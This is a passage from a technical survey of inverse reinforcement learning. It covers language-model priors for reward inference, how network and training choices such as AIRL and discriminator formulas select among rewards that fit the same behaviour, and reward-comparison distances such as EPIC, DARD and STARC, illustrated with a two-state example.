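Other methods give the language model a smaller role. *PARED*, in the previous section, used another model's scores as features, but the developer chose which features to use. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys the field and describes ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model writes the feature functions and IRL combines them into a reward. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses a language model to search over the structure of a robot's reward program, while a separate optimiser fits the program's numbers to a few demonstrations. The survey warns that such code can be precise and still misaligned if the measurements available to it miss something important.

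In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model only to identify which parts of the state matter. Their robot arm carries a mug past a person, a table and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe its state. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o marks the relevant numbers, and a neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations. During training, the method adds random noise to each unmarked number and penalises any resulting change in the reward.

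In simulation, a method that used the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform equally well. On a real arm, masks from the language model cut regret by 45% compared with that method, and correct masks cut it by 59%. The penalty also tolerated mistakes in the masks. When Hwang and colleagues instead deleted the unmarked numbers, correct masks still helped, but masks from the language model gave poor results, especially with more demonstrations, because the data cannot correct a wrong mask after deletion.

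GPT-4o marked every relevant number when the instruction was clear, although 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47% were irrelevant. GPT-5 then compared the demonstration with the shortest path and proposed what the person meant, with an average accuracy of 76%. Clarifying the vague instructions this way cut the irrelevant share to about 30%. The comparison relies on an assumption about how the demonstrator plans, namely that people depart from the shortest path because of something they care about.

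A mask is a weaker prior than a complete reward. It can direct the learner to the laptop, but the learner still has to infer from the demonstrations whether the person wants the mug near the laptop or far from it. The simulated preferences included both, so an unusual preference was no harder to learn as long as the instruction named the right object.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the language model chose both the measurements and how to combine them. For a simulated walking robot, it picked sensible quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them into a reward that discouraged the robot from moving forward. The system learned a second reward component from preferences, and this component first had to cancel the error. Learning was slower than with a crude hand-written reward for keeping the torso upright, although on robot-arm tasks the language model's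 reward was the best of the three starting points tested. The preferences could correct the walking reward because they distinguished moving from standing still, but they could not have corrected an error about a quantity that never varied in the comparisons.

### What names contribute

In the two-state example, suppose Y is called "charging station" and X "corridor". A language model would probably propose that the expert likes being in Y. If X were called "fire" and Y "corridor", it would probably propose that the expert dislikes being in X. The names provide information that no amount of behaviour in this world could, and that information matters once the expert can leave the building, as in the earlier example with an exit.

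But this information is about people in general, and this expert might go to the charging station only to talk to a colleague who works there. More demonstrations in the same building would not reveal this, and an assistant relying on the names would look for a charger in the next building and ignore the colleague. The more unusual the person, the more often such a prior will be wrong, and its confidence may be no lower than for anyone else.

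A language model may also recognise the task. BabyAI's public levels, and code that defines success in them, were online before GRACE existed. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels to address this concern, but only one is informative, because agents trained on the true reward rarely or never solved the other two. On the informative level, which involves matching a door to a key, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on the true reward. GRACE's reward had roughly matched or beaten the true reward on almost all the public levels. Familiarity with those levels may explain the difference, but the new level also requires an extra step of reasoning, and GAIL, which doesn't write code from memory, did badly on it too.

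Renaming things is a more direct test, and researchers have tried it in related problems. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) has language models write programs that predict how an environment works. Replacing meaningful names with less informative ones lowered the performance of its method, Pinductor, across environments. Pinductor's outputs still mentioned MiniGrid, the software on which BabyAI runs, in 48 of 50 runs. This suggests that new labels may not be enough to disguise a familiar environment, though a mention doesn't prove that the model relied on what it remembered. The renaming hurt an older method's performance less and sometimes improved it, possibly because the original names had been misleading.

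The choice of replacement names can also affect performance. In *Lomekwi* (2026), language models had to discover how to combine tools whose names the researchers had changed. When the new names were pronounceable nonsense words such as "skond", one model invented a fantasy game with false hints and victory messages. Another set of labels was so hard to keep track of that the model solved none of 40 episodes. A drop in performance after renaming may therefore come from a misleading new prior or from confusion over the labels, rather than from the loss of useful knowledge.

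A more revealing test for reward inference would keep the familiar names and change the demonstrator's goal. An expert in BabyAI could open any door except the one that matches the key, with no instruction explaining why. If the language model still proposed a reward for opening the matching door, the search could use the demonstrations to correct it. If the demonstrations included only one door, a reward that depended on the door's colour and one that ignored it could both fit, and the language model's prior would determine which was chosen.

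## Network structure and training choices

A neural network can represent rewards that a short list of features cannot. But two networks trained on the same demonstrations can learn different rewards that fit them equally well. The difference often comes from design decisions that engineers make for other reasons, such as keeping training stable.

### Fitting a neural reward

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features in maximum entropy IRL with a network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. Training repeats four steps:

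1. Compute the network's reward for every state.
2. Find the soft-optimal policy for that reward.
3. Work out how often this policy would visit each state, and subtract this from how often the expert did.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the reward where the expert went more often than the policy, and lower it where the policy went more often.

The difference in step 3 is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward. It is zero for every reward in the feasible set, because they all produce the expert's policy and therefore the expert's visits. The loss therefore provides no basis for choosing among them.

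When visits are discounted, the gradient has no component along the feasible set, because shaping changes the expert's return and the policy's return by the same amount. If we replace the network with a table that has one adjustable number for each action in each state, training with small enough steps ends at the member of the feasible set closest to where it started. In the two-state example, a table that starts at zero ends at the same reward that the Gaussian prior gave, even though training used no explicit prior.

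Now add one more weight per state, which both of its actions share. The new model can represent exactly the same rewards as the table, so the extra weights are redundant. They still change the result:

| Model, trained from zero | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per action in each state | −0.83 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| The same, plus a shared weight per state | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
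| One weight per state | −1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The reward for switching out of X goes from positive to negative between the first two rows, even though the data and loss are the same. The shared weight makes the rewards of a state's two actions move together, and it has the same effect as a correlation of 0.5 in the Gaussian process prior described earlier. A real network shares weights in far more complicated ways, so it is hard to predict which rewards its design favours.

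Wulfmeier and colleagues also use weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, and they interpret it as the logarithm of a prior on those weights. For the table, which has one weight per state, this is again the Gaussian prior on rewards. In a deep network, though, small weights don't correspond to small rewards in any simple way. Early stopping also keeps the reward near its starting point. In the table, the reward gap between Y and X grows from zero towards 2.773 during training. Stopping when it reaches 2 gives an agent that moves to Y 73% of the time instead of 80%. Both techniques can therefore leave the reward outside the feasible set.

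### From a classifier to a reward

Solving a planning problem at every training step is impractical in large environments. Adversarial methods such as GAIL instead train a policy alongside a classifier, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the expert. The policy earns a reward for pairs that look like the expert's. An ideal discriminator's log-odds equal the logarithm of the pair's frequency under the expert divided by its frequency under the policy. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and the reward is constant. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

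Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a learned function. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises f plus the entropy of its policy. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half, but this now requires f(s,a) = log π(a|s). The form of the discriminator therefore selects the member of the feasible set with ν = 0, labelled "the moves themselves matter" in the first section. Cao and colleagues interpret a constant value function as the assumption that the demonstrator looks no further than the current step.

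The recovered reward also depends on the assumed source of the expert's randomness. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends AIRL to other measures of randomness, including a form of Tsallis entropy equal to one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. For the two-state expert, this form gives rewards of −0.08 for the usual action and −1.28 for the other, compared with −0.22 and −1.61 under ordinary entropy.

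### Separating the reward from the shaping

Because log π can mislead an agent once the dynamics change, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward that AIRL returns, and h absorbs the shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant, under four conditions:

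- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has only one possible outcome.
- The dynamics link every state to every other, in a sense explained below.
- Training reaches the optimal f.

The two-state example meets the conditions on the dynamics. Setting f equal to log π for all four actions gives h(Y) − h(X) = 2.773 and g(Y) − g(X) = 2.773, so the reward for Y is 2.77 higher than the reward for X. Only a constant remains free, since adding c to both values of h adds c/2 to both values of g. The solutions therefore include one that rewards Y, one that penalises X, and others in between. The starting weights and other details of training determine which one AIRL returns.

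Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. On a chessboard where every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square, each move changes the colour it stands on, so no link joins a black square to a white one. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding −1 to the reward of every black square and 0.9 to that of every white square is a shaping that depends only on the state. It doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent has to alternate between colours. But if a new environment let the agent stand still, the altered reward could make it stop on a white square just to collect the added 0.9.

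Two state-only rewards that fit the same soft-optimal behaviour differ by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which must be the same for every action in s. The reward is therefore unique up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action in each state. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for state-only rewards. These generalise the result of Fu and colleagues.

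Even when the answer is unique, AIRL generally only approximates it if the dynamics are random. For example, if switching from X sometimes fails, the same action can lead to X or Y. The optimal f is log π(a|s) in both cases, but h(s′) differs between them, so the split can't fit both.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the linking condition is too strict and hard to verify. They propose requiring instead that P − I have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between the n states under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy this condition. But it doesn't guarantee a unique reward. If there are two states and every action moves the agent to the other state, the rank is 1, as the condition requires, yet the agent's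 choices make no difference and every state-only reward fits. The proof solves for potentials that leave the reward unchanged, but the ambiguity comes from potentials that change it.

More plausibly, they also attribute AIRL's poor results in some studies to the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the learner. Algorithms that reuse samples from older policies make the updates noisier, and this noise can affect the recovered reward.

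### When the true reward depends on actions

If g can depend on the action as well as the state, every choice of h works because g can make up the difference, so the whole feasible set is available again. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about economics, where utilities usually depend on actions and the state-only assumption rarely holds. When a worker changes jobs, for example, the move itself reduces their utility.

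Keeping g state-only when the true reward depends on actions can distort the learned reward. Suppose the true reward is 2.773 for being in Y, minus 1 for each press of "switch". A soft-optimal expert then switches from X to Y 67% of the time and stays in Y 94% of the time. A state-only reward must predict the same frequency for these two choices, because both lead to Y. On a long record, the best-fitting state-only reward predicts 92% and gives Y a reward about 4.8 higher than X, so it represents the penalty for switching as a stronger preference for Y.

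Comparing the predicted and actual action frequencies could reveal this error, but that check would find no mismatch for the usual expert. If that expert's true reward is 1.39 for the favoured action in each state, a state-only reward still fits the behaviour perfectly, and AIRL infers that the expert values Y.

Some recent methods state the choice openly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) has the user specify a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action in each state, and its guarantees don't depend on a particular network architecture or training procedure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly sets out to estimate a least-squares reward. Stating the choice makes it easier to criticise, but it can still be wrong. In the two-state example, setting the reward for staying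 to zero implies that the expert gains 2.77 by switching from X and loses 2.77 by switching from Y.

### Rewards that prolong or end an episode

Adding a constant to every reward matters when the process can end, as in the earlier example with an exit. Many tasks for adversarial methods do end early, for instance when a robot falls over, so the result depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. The table compares three common formulas. It gives the reward per step when an untrained discriminator always outputs one half, then the results on three tasks after normal training.

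| Formula | Untrained reward | Open the red door | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| log D, always negative | −0.69 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 0 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.11 |

The door results are success rates from *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020). An episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. The other two columns are from *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) and show scores on a scale where the expert scores about 1. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, while HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length. The formula made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, which suggests that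 early endings cause the bias.

An always-positive reward favours staying alive, so an agent may circle near the goal and never reach it. Jena and colleagues show this for an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for expert actions and none for others. Circling yields more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.618, and most applications use values close to 1. An always-negative reward favours ending the episode quickly. This helps if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but not if the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door or falling over.

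These biases can produce competent behaviour even when the agent learns nothing about the expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), an agent trained with a constant positive reward reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions. With a constant negative reward, an agent trained by Jena and colleagues reached the goal in every test on an empty grid and in 65% of tests on a grid with lava. Good performance by an agent trained on a learned reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward captures the expert's goal.

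Jena and colleagues argue that the third formula is unbiased because it can reward expert actions and penalise others. They again assume an ideal discriminator that gives equal and opposite rewards. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell an unskilled learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents then often end episodes early to avoid further penalties. This would explain the formula's failure on Hopper. Positive rewards don't always work either. Wang and Li found that D, its square and its square root each worked on all six robot tasks, but exp(D), which is never below 1, failed on one and did poorly on three others.

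Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of setting it to zero. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found that learning this reward removed the positive formula's advantage on tasks with episodes of varying length. But the method uses the same final state however the episode ended. Jena and colleagues measured a success rate of only 26% on the four-door task, where it matters how an episode ends.

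### Densities, smoothness and inputs

Another approach fits a probability model to the expert's states and actions and uses the log-probability as the reward, without comparing the expert to a learner. This favours whatever the expert did often, whether or not it was the goal. Someone with a long commute, for example, would appear to value driving on the motorway. In the two-state example, the expert spends 80% of its time in Y and therefore stays in Y on 64% of all steps, so this action gets the highest reward, log 0.64. An agent that is soft-optimal for these rewards moves to Y 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the expert, because the expert's preference affects the reward twice, through its choice of action and through how often it was in each state.

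Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation limit how fast a discriminator's output can change as its input changes, so they favour smooth rewards. A strict limit can exclude every reward that fits the behaviour. Whether it does depends on the units of the input, which are therefore part of the prior. Suppose a network encodes X as 0 and Y as 1, and its output can't change faster than its input. A state-only reward from this network can differ by at most 1 between X and Y, and an agent that is soft-optimal for it moves to Y at most 62% of the time. If the engineer encodes Y as 3 instead, the reward can differ by up to 3, which allows the gap of 2.773 needed to fit the behaviour.

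Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation gave the best results overall, and that gradient penalties, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay did nearly as well. On the four easiest tasks, regularisation hardly mattered. Rescaling the inputs often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Discriminators given only states did almost as well as those also given actions, and did better when the demonstrations came from people. Adding AIRL's shaping term made little difference.

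These comparisons measure how well the learner performs in the environment where it trained. Two rewards from the same feasible set would lead to the same score there, so the results can help engineers train a good imitator but can't show which reward each choice favours. For example, discriminators with and without actions nearly tied, but a state-only reward and an action-dependent one can lead to equally good imitation and still produce very different behaviour in other environments.

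The point at which training stops also affects the learned reward. Fu and colleagues explain that the discriminator "forgets" the signal it gave earlier policies, because it trains mainly on the learner's latest behaviour. A reward taken from the end of training may therefore distinguish the expert from a nearly expert learner but be a poor signal for training a new policy from scratch. Fu and colleagues partly counter this by also training the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations.

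### Do trained networks prefer simple rewards?

In supervised learning, networks tend to fit broad patterns before fine detail, and they often learn a simple rule when several fit the labels. If this also held for IRL, a network might learn a simple, general goal rather than a complicated reward that fits equally well. In an experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a network learned to reward the absence of a goal block, but this is not evidence that the tendency holds for IRL, because the network was trained on true rewards with supervised learning.

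Training in IRL uses the same kind of gradient, so some preference for simple functions probably carries over, but it is less clear which function has to be simple. Without the split into g and h, AIRL's network has to learn log π, which describes the expert's behaviour and may be complicated even when the goal is simple. With the split, if g can depend on actions, the simplest h is zero. All of log π then ends up in g, so the method returns a description of the expert's behaviour as the reward.

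AIRL's experiments don't settle the question. On the simulated robots and the maze, Fu and colleagues used a two-layer network for h but a linear function for g, so the rewards that their agents reused in altered environments had to be simple.

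## Canonical representatives for comparing and reading rewards

To find out which reward a method returns, researchers can give it demonstrations from an agent whose reward they know, then compare the two rewards. Comparing them entry by entry doesn't work. In the two-state example, "Y is good" and "X is bad" differ by 2.77 in every entry, yet they are the same reward as long as the process never ends. Very different rewards can also look alike. If we divide "Y is good" and its negative by 100, no entry differs by more than 0.06, but one reward sends an agent to Y and the other to X.

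The usual alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes how it can mislead. A good reward can fail the test if the training algorithm doesn't find a good policy. A bad reward can also pass. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, so the mistake has no effect until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

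A canonicalisation is a rule that replaces every reward in an equivalence class with one agreed member, the canonical representative. It works like reducing fractions to their lowest terms, where 2/4 and 3/6 both become 1/2. Once researchers have decided which rewards count as equivalent, they can canonicalise two rewards and measure the distance between the results without training an agent.

### EPIC

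Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor, which never affect optimal behaviour. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), starts from the canonical form

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The reward may now also depend on the next state s′. S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s,a,s′) and the average of R(s,A,S′) by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term with R(s′,A,S′) cancels changes in the potential of s′, and the last term removes constants.

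The distance between two rewards is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms over a set of transitions called the coverage distribution. The correlation does not depend on the rewards' scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

Gleave and colleagues compared rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. EPIC gave a distance of 0 between a reward for reaching a goal and a rescaled and shaped version that looked quite different. Two other rewards, one of which included a cliff, were 0.27 apart. These two have the same optimal route when every move succeeds, so the rollout method could treat them as equivalent. But if the agent sometimes slips, the reward with the cliff makes a longer route around the cliff worthwhile.

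EPIC can be computed without the dynamics, but it can miss differences between rewards on transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward to exploit this. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions and less than 0.0001 on an expert's transitions. On a mixture of the two, which reached the far side of the wall more often, the distance rose to 0.40. Agents trained on this reward got an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true one. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

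They also prove that planning with reward R₂ when the true reward is R₁ loses at most

16K‖R₁‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if either optimal policy makes some transition much more often than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound holds for any dynamics with adequate coverage, but it can be very loose.

### Two distances for the same pair

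The log-policy reward, log π(a|s), and the state-only reward "Y is good", both from earlier sections, explain the two-state expert equally well. The table gives their EPIC canonical forms, computed with uniform distributions over states and actions. It lists every combination of state, action and next state, including those that can occur only if "stay" and "switch" exchange their effects.

| Transition | World where it occurs | Log-policy reward | "Y is good" |
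|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay, to X | Original | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| X, switch, to Y | Original | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Y, stay, to Y | Original | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Y, switch, to X | Original | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| X, stay, to Y | Swapped | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| X, switch, to X | Swapped | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Y, stay, to X | Swapped | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Y, switch, to Y | Swapped | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The canonical forms are identical on the four transitions that can occur in the original world, giving a distance of 0, and opposite on the other four, giving a distance of 1. With uniform coverage of all eight, the agreement and disagreement cancel, so the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71, the same as for two unrelated rewards.

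Both distances are correct, but they measure different things. In the original world, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so an engineer who will never change the controls can use either reward. In the swapped world, they rank the policies in opposite orders, which is why the agent with the log-policy reward ended up in X in the earlier example. An engineer who doesn't know which world the agent will face has good reason to treat the rewards as different.

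The example also shows how loose the regret bound can be. With uniform coverage of all eight transitions, K is 8. If we measure the size of "Y is good" by its root mean square, the bound on the loss is about 355, but no policy in either world can lose more than 2.77.

### Staying close to possible transitions

A reward learned from data may return arbitrary numbers for transitions that never occur. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. EPIC uses such transitions in its averages, even when the coverage distribution contains only real ones. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), changes the canonical form to

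C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

In DARD, a model of the dynamics generates S′ as a successor of s and S″ as a successor of s′. DARD also removes shaping and scale, and in the two-state example it gives a distance of 0 on the original world's transitions.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Wulfe and colleagues constructed a reward that was correct up to shaping on possible transitions and pure noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. Agents trained on this reward did at least as well as agents trained on the true one, so DARD was the more useful measure in this environment. Replacing the exact dynamics with a learned model barely changed DARD's distances in this test.

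DARD still uses some impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and not S′. For example, if a robot can step left or right, the last term may include a jump from one step left of its current position to two steps right of it. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance at each step. The differences it measures are then so small that noise in the learned reward can hide them.

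DARD's theoretical guarantees are weaker than EPIC's. Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on regret. *Calculus on MDPs* points out that the DARD formula can move a reward out of its shaping class, so its output doesn't always represent that class. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism and adds an example in which DARD assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that are both zero on every possible transition. However, the example only works if the coverage distribution includes impossible transitions, and Wulfe and colleagues drew their coverage distribution from agents acting in the environment.

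### STARC and a two-sided guarantee

Skalse and colleagues fix the environment and treat two rewards as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order there. A canonical representative must then remove one more kind of difference. Suppose switching from X works 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving in Y is then equivalent to a reward of 0.9 for pressing "switch" in X, whether or not the switch works. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward of any action.

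Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances with three steps. A linear canonicalisation removes shaping and S′-redistribution, division by a norm removes scale, and a metric then measures the distance between the results. One canonicalisation that is easy to compute is

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under R, such as the policy that acts at random. This is the advantage of action a, measured against that policy instead of the best one.

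Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how much return under R₁ can be lost by switching to a policy that R₂ rates at least as highly. As a share of the gap between the best and worst returns under R₁, the loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and there is always a pair of policies for which it is at least a smaller constant times that distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC's upper bound depends instead on the size of the reward, which shaping can increase without limit. Adding a potential of 1,000 to X makes "Y is good" hundreds of times larger but leaves the gap between the best and worst returns at 2.77.

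The lower bound is possible because the environment is fixed. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can give a lower bound that holds in every environment. If the next state is always random and the reward doesn't depend on actions, every policy has the same return, so no mistake in the reward can lead to a worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for STARC with the canonicalisation above. With a different pair of norms, EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.05, so a good canonicalisation doesn't guarantee a good distance.

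STARC requires the dynamics, or samples from them, and an estimate of V. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, sampling error distorted the estimated distances. A shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90 instead of the exact value of 0, and the negative of the true reward scored 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, but a score of 0.90 alone would not show that the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward.

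### Distances from incomplete data

Recent work has concentrated on datasets that contain only a small part of the possible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how the sampled version of EPIC fails on such data. They took eight states, gave every transition a reward of 1 and added random shaping 1,000 times. When the sample included every transition, the canonical reward of a chosen transition never varied. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. EPIC's averages omit the missing rewards, so the shaping no longer cancels.

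Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance builds its averages from the successors that appear in the data, then adds terms to cancel the remaining potentials. Like EPIC, it comes with an upper bound on regret. The proof that it resists missing data assumes that few transitions from a state to its own successors are missing. Nyanhongo's team decided against STARC because estimating a value function can take as much computation as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid.

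Another approach compares how two rewards rank whole trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to score learned rewards against true ones because training policies would take too much computation. Shaping adds a term that depends on the starting state, so it can change the ranking of trajectories that start in different states.

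The best measure of error also depends on what the reward is for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that some natural measures are not symmetric. Suppose one reward has a single best policy, while under another reward that policy and a second one are tied for best. Planning with the first reward loses nothing under the second, but planning with the second may select the other policy, which may do much worse under the first. A symmetric distance such as EPIC cannot represent this difference.

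All these scores depend on a trustworthy reference reward, and a benchmark's own reward may not be trustworthy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which language models write and revise reward code, and it uses EPIC to measure how much the rewards change between revisions. Human raters also watched policies trained to control a simulated humanoid. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped backwards scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from this benchmark reward would have the same fault.

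### Picking a member to read

People also canonicalise rewards to make them easier to read. *Calculus on MDPs* proposes using the member of each shaping class that has zero divergence. This means that, for a chosen set of transition weights, the weighted total of rewards on transitions out of each state equals γ times the weighted total on transitions into it. Each class contains exactly one such reward, which is also the member with the smallest weighted sum of squares.

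This representative uses only possible transitions and always stays in the shaping class. It removes shaping but not scale or S′-redistribution, and it has no regret bound of its own. It requires a list of the possible transitions and a set of weights. *Calculus on MDPs* warns against hiding the choice of weights, because in a continuous space even "uniform" weights depend on the units.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) generalise this to a rule that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They prove that, for any such rule, exactly one reward in a soft-optimal expert's feasible set satisfies it.

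To derive the previous section's rewards, which set "stay" to zero, we treat the log-policy reward as the true reward and compute the value of always staying. This is −3.22 in X and −0.45 in Y. Switching once from X and then staying in Y is worth −0.45, which is 2.77 more than staying in X. Switching from Y is worth 2.77 less than staying there. These differences are the normalised rewards. They are also advantages over a fixed policy, so the economists' anchor is the same as STARC's canonicalisation with "always stay" as the policy.

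Here are five conventions applied to the same expert in the original world:

| Convention | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards average to zero in each state | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Zero divergence, equal weights | −0.83 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Zero divergence, weighted by the expert's visits | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.78 |
| "Stay" is zero | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
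| "Switch" is zero | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |

EPIC, DARD and STARC with a random policy all give the first row here. The second row is also the MAP reward under the Gaussian prior in the section on Bayesian IRL. The expert's behaviour is the same in every row, but switching out of X looks very rewarding, mildly rewarding, neutral or mildly penalised depending on the convention.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

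Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, choose the representative that is easiest to read. Their method adds shaping to a learned reward and adjusts the potential by gradient descent to minimise a cost. They tried two kinds:

- The sparsity cost is the average of abs(r), or of log(1 + abs(r)), over transitions. It favours rewards that are mostly close to zero.
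- The smoothness cost applies the same functions to the difference between one step's reward and the next, so it favours rewards that change little over time.

They recommend showing users the results of several costs, since a reward can be readable for different reasons.

Jenner and Gleave tested two rewards on a 10 × 10 grid. One gave 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They obscured each reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, which made the goal or path hard to make out in heatmaps. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original pattern in every case, even for the path reward, which is not sparse.

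Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. For mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, preprocessing made the plots of rewards learned from preferences much simpler but left some noise. Learned rewards on the grids stayed hard to read. Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors, because shaping alone could not remove it. If so, preprocessing is useful even when the plot stays messy, since it separates harmless shaping from mistakes that could change behaviour.

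A simpler plot can still suggest the wrong motive. In the two-state example, either sparsity cost would turn "Y is good" into the reward the L1 penalty selected earlier (the last row of the table above). That reward seems to describe someone who cares about staying. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent trained on the original may not behave as the simplified version suggests.

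### A label for the class

A canonical form identifies an equivalence class of rewards but gives no evidence about which member is the true one. Amin and Singh rescale every state-only reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This turns "X is bad" into 0 for X and 1 for Y, which looks like "Y is good". The change is harmless if the process runs forever, but not if the expert can leave, as in the earlier example with an exit.

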